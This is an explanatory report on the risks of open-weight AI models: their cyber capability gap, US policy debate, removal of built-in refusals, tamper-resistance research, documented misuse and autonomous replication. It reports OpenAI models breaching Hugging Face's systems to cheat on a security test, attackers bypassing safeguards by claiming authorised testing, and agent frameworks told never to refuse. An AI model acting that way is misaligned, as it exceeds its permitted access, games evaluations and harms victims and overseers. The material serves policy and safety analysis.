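Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, had similarly weak safeguards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested it. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks and helped with them without refusing, though it was well behind the leading US models.

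### How much protection does a lag give?

People often measure the progress of open-weight models by how many months they are behind the best hosted models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The shorter estimate comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually need an expert. AISI gave each model five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

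The longer estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One required 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thought would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gave this result less weight because it used fewer networks than individual tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations.

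AISI's estimate covers only cybersecurity and may not hold for biology. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months.

Defenders can use a leading hosted model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers can download a model with similar skills. This only works if defenders have access to the hosted model and people install the fixes in time. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI pointed out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot.

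A few months would help even less against a biological threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Open-weight models can be far less capable than hosted ones even when they trail by only a short time. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. On CAISI's exploit-building test, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. AISI said it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. If they do, the delay will only have postponed the resulting dangers.

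Open-weight models can also make up for some of the difference by being cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

The gap does not stop people from misusing hosted models in the meantime. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentioned a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks.

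### The dispute over restrictions in the United States

Kimi K3 also set off a political argument. It performed nearly as well as leading US models, and within days there were reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reported that, the year before, the US Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese AI companies' software.

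On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter against prohibiting open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and PPC Land counted 77 three days later. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 by 3 August.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that outsiders can find and fix more faults when they can examine a model directly. They warned that hosted models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argued that open-weight models give smaller organisations access to advanced AI, increase competition and let customers keep control of their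 data.

Many signatories would also benefit commercially from open-weight models. Nvidia sells the processors that run them, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Commercial interest explains less well why OpenAI and Google signed, since they mostly offer hosted models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that both joined over the following weekend.

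Anthropic, which competes with open-weight models, did not sign. On 27 July Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that barring US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would not stop criminals from using them. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or hosted.

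The Next Web saw a tension between this position and Anthropic's objection in June to the order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had argued that other models offered the same capability, which is a marginal-risk argument much like those for publishing weights. However, Anthropic could still add safeguards before restoring access.

Amodei and the signatories both opposed a blanket ban. But the signatories thought wide access would generally help defenders, while Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers, especially in biology. Each could be right about a different kind of threat. A defender can fix a software flaw with an update, but protecting people against even a well-understood biological virus can take years.

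They also disagreed about how much evidence a restriction requires. The signatories wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wanted tests before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is risky when the developer can't recall the model. But a test that no model can conclusively pass could become a ban in practice, unless regulators decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

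Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which the developer decides how widely to share a model based on the risks found in testing. For example, a company could give vetted researchers access to a more dangerous model and publish the weights of a safer one. For this to work, developers in different countries would need to follow similar rules. Amodei accepted that tests would have to be global and thought China might cooperate because it is also vulnerable to biological weapons.

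Existing US oversight was much narrower. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework provided for cyber-risk reviews of some hosted models but did not yet cover open-weight ones. British and US government bodies have recognised that withholding weights is among the strongest safeguards, but Zhang found no clear mechanism for deciding when a developer should withhold them.

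## What happens to built-in refusals once people have the weights?

A model's refusals still work in a freshly downloaded copy, but anyone who can alter the weights can remove the refusals. People have done this to thousands of open-weight models and shared the modified versions, which they usually call "uncensored" or "abliterated". These versions keep most of the original model's knowledge and skill.

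### Why refusals come off

A language model picks up most of its knowledge while learning to predict text. The much shorter training that teaches it to refuse requests changes how it uses that knowledge but leaves most of it in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that called such changes a "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

Someone with the weights can train the model further to comply, or edit the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that leads to a refusal. Either method takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, because they don't have to teach the model anything about weapons or hacking.

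People can also weaken refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material had this effect. A company that adapts a model for its customers could therefore publish a less safe version without meaning to.

### The Safety Gap study

How much danger refusals prevent depends on what the model knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this in five sizes of Meta's Llama-3 (1 to 405 billion weights) and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion).

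The researchers tested each model's knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions were harmless, but a model that could answer them would probably have more dangerous knowledge too. They counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not affect the score. To test whether each model would help with harmful requests, they asked it 1,111 openly harmful questions and used an automated grader to judge whether it complied.

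Each model's score is its share of correct answers multiplied by the share of harmful requests it complied with. The safety gap is the difference between the score of the released model and that of a version with its refusals stripped out.

The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and stripping out their refusals barely changed it. But stripping raised the share of harmful requests they complied with from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

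The gap grows with size because a model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero, however capable it is. By these figures, the smallest model would score about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81 at 95% compliance. At 5% compliance, they would score about 0.03 and 0.04. A developer that tested only the released versions would see almost no increase in danger between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion.

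Removing refusals sometimes made the models worse at other things. Doing it through further training lowered the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to larger models. Editing the weights directly had little effect on quality, so developers can't count on the removal of refusals to ruin a model.

The scores are rough. Multiplying the two results assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. Guessing also gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score 0.25. And the study covered only two families of models, neither with special defences against tampering. The trend with model size is more reliable than the scores, because it depends only on larger models knowing more and on people being able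 to remove their refusals.

### A ten-minute job

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used free software to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. The Irish Times carried the journalists' report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

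The newspaper also ran tests with Alice, an AI safety group. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with its refusals removed answered a question about releasing chlorine gas in a crowded indoor space, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

These tests show how quickly a model can be made to answer, but not whether its answers were correct or more useful than a web search. Llama 3.3 also had weaker refusals to begin with. Dombrowski and colleagues had found that the released version complied with harmful requests much more often than other Llama-3 models.

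Meta declined to comment. According to Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*, Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluated its models rigorously before launch. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing maliciously fine-tuned versions before release.

Until late 2025, stripping a model of its refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally. Then a programmer released software that automated the process. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that people published about 89 stripped models a month on Hugging Face in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts publishing them grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

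Companies also sell access to models with safeguards removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 a Palo Alto start-up launched a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. Z.ai had announced its two-week delay in publishing the weights 17 days earlier.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But users don't need the skill if someone else has already removed the safeguards and uploaded the modified model. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore mainly stop people who don't look for a copy without them.

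### How many stripped models are there?

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site hosted more than 6,500 uncensored models in July 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found more than 11,000. The totals differ because the two sources counted different things, not because the number fell.

| Source | What it counted | How | Result |
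|---|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | Models on Hugging Face in July 2026 | Tags such as "uncensored" | Over 6,500 |
| CBS News | Models on Hugging Face | Search results for "abliterated" | Over 8,000 |
| 10a Labs | Hugging Face uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 | Keyword searches and known publishers' pages, sorted by an AI model | 3,471 newly stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies |
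| The Irish Times | Models made with one stripping program | The programmer's own claim | Over 3,500, downloaded 13 million times |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Models on Hugging Face and similar sites | Software that traced links between models, starting from a few known examples | Over 11,000 |

A figure of 6,000 to 7,000 is therefore reasonable for models openly labelled as stripped in mid-2026, but it misses unlabelled ones and can count the same model several times. Much of the duplication comes from users who compress a stripped model to run on a home computer, then upload the result. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original. Its own count is also uncertain, because no human checked how the AI model had sorted the uploads.

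It is also hard to tell from the labels how well the stripping worked. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, far more than an ordinary model does but well short of all of them.

None of these counts measures how many people use stripped models. An upload may have no users, or it could have thousands if it runs behind a popular website. The 13 million downloads come closer, but one person or automated system can download many models many times.

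10a Labs has better evidence on use from GitHub, where it found 1,643 applications that ran on or recommended stripped models. Programmers published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up before the surge in newly stripped models, around the time a popular software catalogue was making such models easy to install. One family of models accounted for 30% of the applications, largely because the catalogue offered it by default. The supply of stripped models seems to affect their use less than how convenient they are.

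10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. These labels describe what the programmers designed and don't cover how anyone used it.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make built-in safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights until the tampering stops working. Another disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, so that later training has less to build on. A related set of methods, called unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

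These defences usually look much weaker in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often reported resistance to harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In independent tests, even the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps (single adjustments to the weights), and others failed within dozens. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) said that fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning techniques.

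One reason for the discrepancy is that researchers tend to train a model to resist a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can use others. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried nine kinds of tampering, with many variations of each, on 21 open-weight models. Five of the models were versions of a Llama-3 model with added defences.

Each answer to a harmful request received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

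The researchers reported the most successful version of each attack, and many other versions were less effective. This worst case is still a fair standard for an open-weight model, because an attacker can keep trying in private.

Some defences last longer, but Casper and colleagues found that these tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

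### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up better. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. It removed about 8% of the documents, many of them harmless. A milder version added a classifier in the last part of training to keep some of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

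The filtered models did poorly on a test of biology relevant to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training had withstood.

That is still only about 0.05% as much text as the original training data. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the right material may be harder for an attacker, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

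Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied relevant text along with a question, the filtered models could use it to answer. A model that can search the web might find such text itself. An existing defence, added after training, helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text. An expert would probably still get more out of the same documents than a novice. The same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large ones.

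Filtering also looks less promising outside biology. Casper and colleagues concluded that it works best for removing whole fields of technical knowledge and does little to prevent simpler behaviours, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. A filtered model can therefore still lose its refusals. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

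Filtering is the most promising built-in safeguard so far, but it is unclear how well it would work in the most capable models. The models in the experiment were small, and the unfiltered one got only about half of the biology questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. A larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text. OpenAI's lighter filtering of gpt-oss had no clear effect on its biology scores. Casper and O'Brien led both the experiment and the later review that recommends filtering, so more independent tests would help.

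### What hosting sites remove

Hugging Face can take down a model stripped of its refusals if the model breaks its rules, and it can suspend accounts. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must reduce the risk of misuse before they upload some kinds of content, and the company says clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Hugging Face can also restrict models outside the listed categories case by case, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for doing so.

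In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but that many others remained. A model labelled "uncensored" is harder to judge than one advertised for crime, because someone might want it for fiction or legitimate security work. Casper and colleagues say that sites that host many models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules, and testing thousands of them would be expensive.

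10a Labs suggests that a few accounts matter much more than the rest. Over a thousand accounts published newly stripped models, but three produced 52% of the repackaged copies. Removing those three would affect more models than pursuing the original publishers one by one. However, one of the three handled stripped models only incidentally, as part of a library of more than 26,000. Much of the repackaging is also automated, so other people could take it over. Another of the three, which produced 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models persist elsewhere.

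People can also move models between sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users uploaded over 5,000 image models that imitated real people to Hugging Face after Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned them.

Taking stripped models out of the popular catalogues could still reduce casual use, since the GitHub evidence suggests that programmers mostly choose ones that are easy to install.

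## What harm and what benefit have been traced to freely copied models?

The best-documented harm involves open image models, which offenders use to make child sexual abuse material. In 2026 investigators also found that open-weight language models had been used in computer break-ins at companies and public bodies. The evidence on terrorism, and on the large-scale disruption some people predicted, is still mainly tests and warnings. The number of downloadable models stripped of their safeguards does not measure how people have used them.

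### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026). That was 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most extreme category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

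AI-generated material is still a small share of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) sees. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) counted 491 reports containing it in 2025, up from 193. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) put the IWF's confirmed reports of all kinds that year at 312,030, so roughly one in 600 contained realistic AI-generated material. The share was higher among videos, as the 3,443 AI-generated videos were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos listed in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

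These totals count images and videos, not the models that made them. The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, and its analysts have seen members of dark-web forums warn each other against cloud-based models, fearing that a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such a model for this purpose. This is good evidence about those forums, whose members care a great deal about anonymity, but weaker evidence about people elsewhere. The IWF also finds AI-generated material on ordinary websites, including chatbot services, and complains that some companies have launched image tools without adequate safeguards.

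An image file seldom shows whether an open model made it. The file sometimes carries a record of the software used, but the person who made the image can delete that record. Open models probably produced much of the AI-generated child sexual abuse material counted by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), but its totals can't be used to calculate what percentage.

The link to open weights is clearer for custom models. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, is the best-known image model that people can download and retrain. With a few dozen pictures and a home computer, an offender can train a small add-on file that makes such a model produce images of a particular child. In December 2025 IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some trained on images of identified abuse victims. One woman, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was a small child when her abuser photographed her. She is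 now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on those photographs and shared the models for free.

Here the open model let forum members make pictures and retrain the model unobserved. A hosted service with poor safeguards could produce some of the same images. But a company that offered to train a custom model would receive the training pictures and could report the customer, which the forum members want to avoid. People direct the whole process, from choosing the training pictures to sharing the results.

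More recent figures are harder to interpret. British children made 420 reports of suspected faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have come from ordinary editing software, and the children usually had no way of knowing which model, if any, had produced them.

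### Break-ins where investigators named the model

In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek models in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. They gained access to, or took data from, 10 of them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the campaign in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026).

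The attackers used Cairn, a free program for testing a network's defences. Cairn gives a model a goal and the findings so far, and the model chooses one action. Cairn runs the action and records the result, then repeats the process until the model judges that the goal is met, no options remain or the operator stops it. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), the attackers often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

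The models therefore did most of the planning and the work. People chose the targets and, for at least one, supplied shared passwords they already had. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. One person or a small team had targeted 19 organisations within two weeks.

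Cairn's standard instructions tell a model never to refuse, and the attackers added a claim that every job was authorised security testing. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek refused, so the attackers did not need models with their safeguards removed. They may not have needed private copies either, since both developers also offer hosted access and the models' names don't show where they ran.

Three other cases from 2026 involved DeepSeek's open-weight models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers a spying group that the company links to China. Unit 42 investigated a hacker based in Zhuhai, China. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on four groups that CrowdStrike had studied.

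| Attackers | Models | What people did | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, October | Mostly DeepSeek, plus a commercial model CrowdStrike could not identify | Gave instructions at decision points and supplied previously leaked data | Activity inside nine organisations, out of more than 200 targeted |
| Zhuhai hacker, May | DeepSeek, through the developer's own hosted service | Set the model a task, and carried out other attacks by hand | The model's attacks failed; the manual ones took data from three organisations |
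| Four groups, May to August | Mostly Claude, with some DeepSeek | Set up campaigns to run unattended for long periods | One group compromised at least 15 organisations |

The hacker in the Zhuhai case used DeepSeek's own service, so it made no difference that the model's weights were public. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. OpenAI's safeguards had blocked requests, and OpenAI had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign.

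The four groups also got past Claude's safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised testing. ARTEX, the program Vapor Panda used, can apparently work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Lawfare described another intruder, who gave Claude Opus 4.5 vague instructions and let it work out the details. The article's author thought a model running on the hacker's own machine could now do the same job.

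Hosted models could therefore have supplied much of the help in these cases, which limits the marginal risk attributable to open weights. On hosted models, the attackers would have faced more refusals and been more likely to lose their accounts. Anthropic's experience with the chikungunya platform suggests that these obstacles slow determined users but don't stop them.

A campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated, may come closest to a case of attackers using a private copy of a model. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes the language model as running on the attackers' own server. That could mean they had the weights there, or only that the server passed requests to a hosted model. The attackers first broke in by hand. Once they had installed the AI agent, it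 took three to four days to reach accounts that controlled the whole network.

In each of these campaigns, a person decided to attack, even where the model then worked alone for hours. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. The security company Sysdig, however, had claimed in July to have found the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. Nambiar and Sysdig may be defining autonomy differently, since a program can run an entire attack by itself after a person has launched it.

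### Terrorism and large-scale disruption

It is harder to say how much terrorists use open models. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against extremists' use of technology, has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. It links them to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. These figures do not show how many cases involved an open model, or whether any attackers would have failed without AI. Boko Haram's reported use of AI mostly involved closed models.

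Tech Against Terrorism also tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests for help with terrorist activity. It sent each request once, without follow-up questions or tricks. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave meaningful help. Two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the ordinary models, Anthropic's hosted Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

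The results suggest that a hosted model might provide some of the same help, especially if the user claims to be a researcher. That claim raised compliance from 17% to 42% with the technical content unchanged. But in this laboratory test, people asked only single questions and nobody tried to carry out the answers.

Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make existing methods more efficient without transforming them, because terrorists have usually preferred cheap and simple tools. The counterargument, which concerns possible rather than recorded harm, is that models with their safeguards removed are becoming cheap and simple too, and no company can see who is using them.

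Predictions of widespread damage from hacking are also uncertain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, collected warnings from April that Anthropic's Mythos would cause a disaster or chaos in the wrong hands. He argued that GLM-5.3 was now about as capable as Mythos, yet little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Sceptics had made a similar argument against predictions of spam from LLaMA.

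By 30 October Lambert was less sure. People had disclosed so many serious software flaws that month that some called it "Black October". He still expected companies to cope, but no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for what was coming. The disclosures don't show which models people used to find the flaws. They can also indicate successful defence, since people have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

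In a more direct demonstration, the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to put such a page online and attract visitors before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. The experiment showed that an open model could help with a serious step in an attack, but it did not show that criminals had used one that way.

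### Why the known cases are an undercount

Investigators of private copies have no developer's records to search, so they depend on evidence from victims or mistakes by attackers. In the Zhuhai case, the hacker's AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the whole operation. The four groups CrowdStrike studied had left their systems openly accessible on the web. More careful attackers would be less likely to appear in such reports.

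Investigators who discover an attack may not learn which model was used. OODA Loop reported that the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 could not always identify the models used by Chinese state-linked groups. Attackers can also use other people's models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that Symantec researchers set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The operators of a hacking tool sent it their full instructions, which told the model to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners without asking for approval. If the model had been real, its owner would have paid for the computing and the traces would have led to the owner's server.

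Image offenders can avoid investigators even more easily, because they can generate material on an offline computer and exchange it over encrypted networks. The IWF cannot monitor either activity.

There is almost certainly more misuse than anyone has documented, but how much more depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Suppose investigators know of ten attacks with private copies. If they detect half of all such attacks, the true number is 20. If they detect 1%, it is 1,000. The rate probably also varies a great deal between kinds of harm. A company may notice that someone has stolen its data, whereas a child may never learn that someone has made an image of them.

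A mass-casualty attack would be obvious even if nobody could identify the model that helped plan it, so the absence of a known case is some evidence that open models have not yet caused harm on that scale. A lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that they have not caused fraud or harassment, which can be common without attracting much attention.

Some counts may also be too high. When investigators find DeepSeek's name in a log, the user may have been using a hosted service, as in Zhuhai, rather than a copy of the weights.

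### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model came after an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset, used it to run code on one of the company's computers, moved from there into several internal systems, and took some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's logs contained more than 17,000 events, far too many for its staff to read quickly.

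In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it first sent the logs to leading hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

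The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and staff used it to reconstruct the order of events, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running a private copy also kept the logs, and any credentials in them, within the company.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know what had attacked it. The attackers were a group of OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, that were trying to cheat on a security test. OpenAI still held the weights of those models, and the defenders used the open model. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact.

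Hugging Face has a stake in the debate because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them and told Fortune that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In its own account, the company was more cautious. It said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack.

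A hosted model could probably have done the analysis if its developer had approved Hugging Face's security team in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some organisations. But advance approval is little help to an organisation that only discovers the need during an attack, and the logs would still have gone to another company.

GLM-5.2 was useful here because it would examine attack code. A few weeks later, the Cairn attackers used the same model for 13 of their 25 operations. Its developer could not allow the first use of a downloaded copy while preventing the second.

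### Research, privacy and cost

Open models also help people find security flaws before an attack. A cybersecurity company called Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the live networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that experts expect more attacks soon as powerful AI becomes accessible, but think defences will improve over time. The contest is good evidence that an open model can be competitive at this work, though it doesn't show how many of the flaws a team with a hosted model would have missed.

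Research on safeguards depends more directly on access to weights. Dombrowski et al. and Hossain et al., for example, had to alter the models they studied. A developer could give selected researchers similar access to a hosted model, but it would then decide who could study its product and on what terms.

CBS News reported that open-weight models tend to be cheaper for businesses and easier to customise. They also let an organisation process confidential records without sending them to an AI company, but the records are protected only if the organisation secures its own server. Symantec's decoy, which imitated the common mistake of leaving an AI service open to the internet, received more than 127,000 outside requests.

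Nobody has a good count of these benefits either. A hospital that runs a model privately to protect its patients' records leaves no log with the developer, and download figures don't show whether a user is a hospital, a hobbyist or a criminal. Published examples such as Hugging Face's are selective, because companies are more likely to publicise a success than a case where an open model gave them bad advice.

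## Why was autonomous replication made a danger threshold?

The researchers who proposed autonomous replication as a threshold in 2023 were thinking about a model that could pay for its own computers and keep running after people tried to stop it. Such a model would no longer need a person to obtain it, set it running and choose the target, as people did in the documented cases of harm from open models.

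Much of the early work came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined a set of abilities they called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and tested whether the models available then had them. Governments and leading AI companies soon took up the idea, though the companies later gave it less weight.

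### The four abilities

A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself: make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; use money or other resources to get more computing power; install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve them; and recognise when a plan is failing and try another.

Copying is only one part of autonomous replication. A system that could copy itself but not earn money would stop running when it could no longer pay its costs. Suppose each copy earns 10% more per month than it costs to run, and spends the surplus on further copies. The number of copies doubles about every seven months, so one becomes a thousand in six years. If each copy earns 10% less than it costs, the number halves in about the same time. Real growth would also depend on how much paid work the copies could find and how many of them people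 shut down.

### Why the risk becomes hard to bound

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it for a limited time and estimates how much harm it could do. Kinniment and colleagues argued that such estimates become much less reliable if the model can spread outside human control. The developer would then have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over several years.

The copies could spend their earnings on faster computers, fine-tune themselves, write better supporting software and possibly train more advanced successors. They could also try to develop a specific dangerous skill, such as designing biological weapons. A test that found no such skill before release would be weak evidence about what the copies could do years later. Even without new skills, a large population of copies could cause serious harm through ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes.

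Autonomous replication matters in this argument, even though it harms nobody by itself, because other estimates of a model's risk depend on people being able to limit how long the model runs and how many copies exist.

The argument about scale is stronger than the one about self-improvement. Criminals already make money from ransomware, so more copies of a model could mean more attacks, up to the limits of available hardware and victims. It is less certain that copies could make themselves much more capable, since that might take far more research skill and computing power than they need to keep running. But a developer that couldn't rule this out would have trouble estimating the most harm the copies could do.

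### A threshold that allows for leaks

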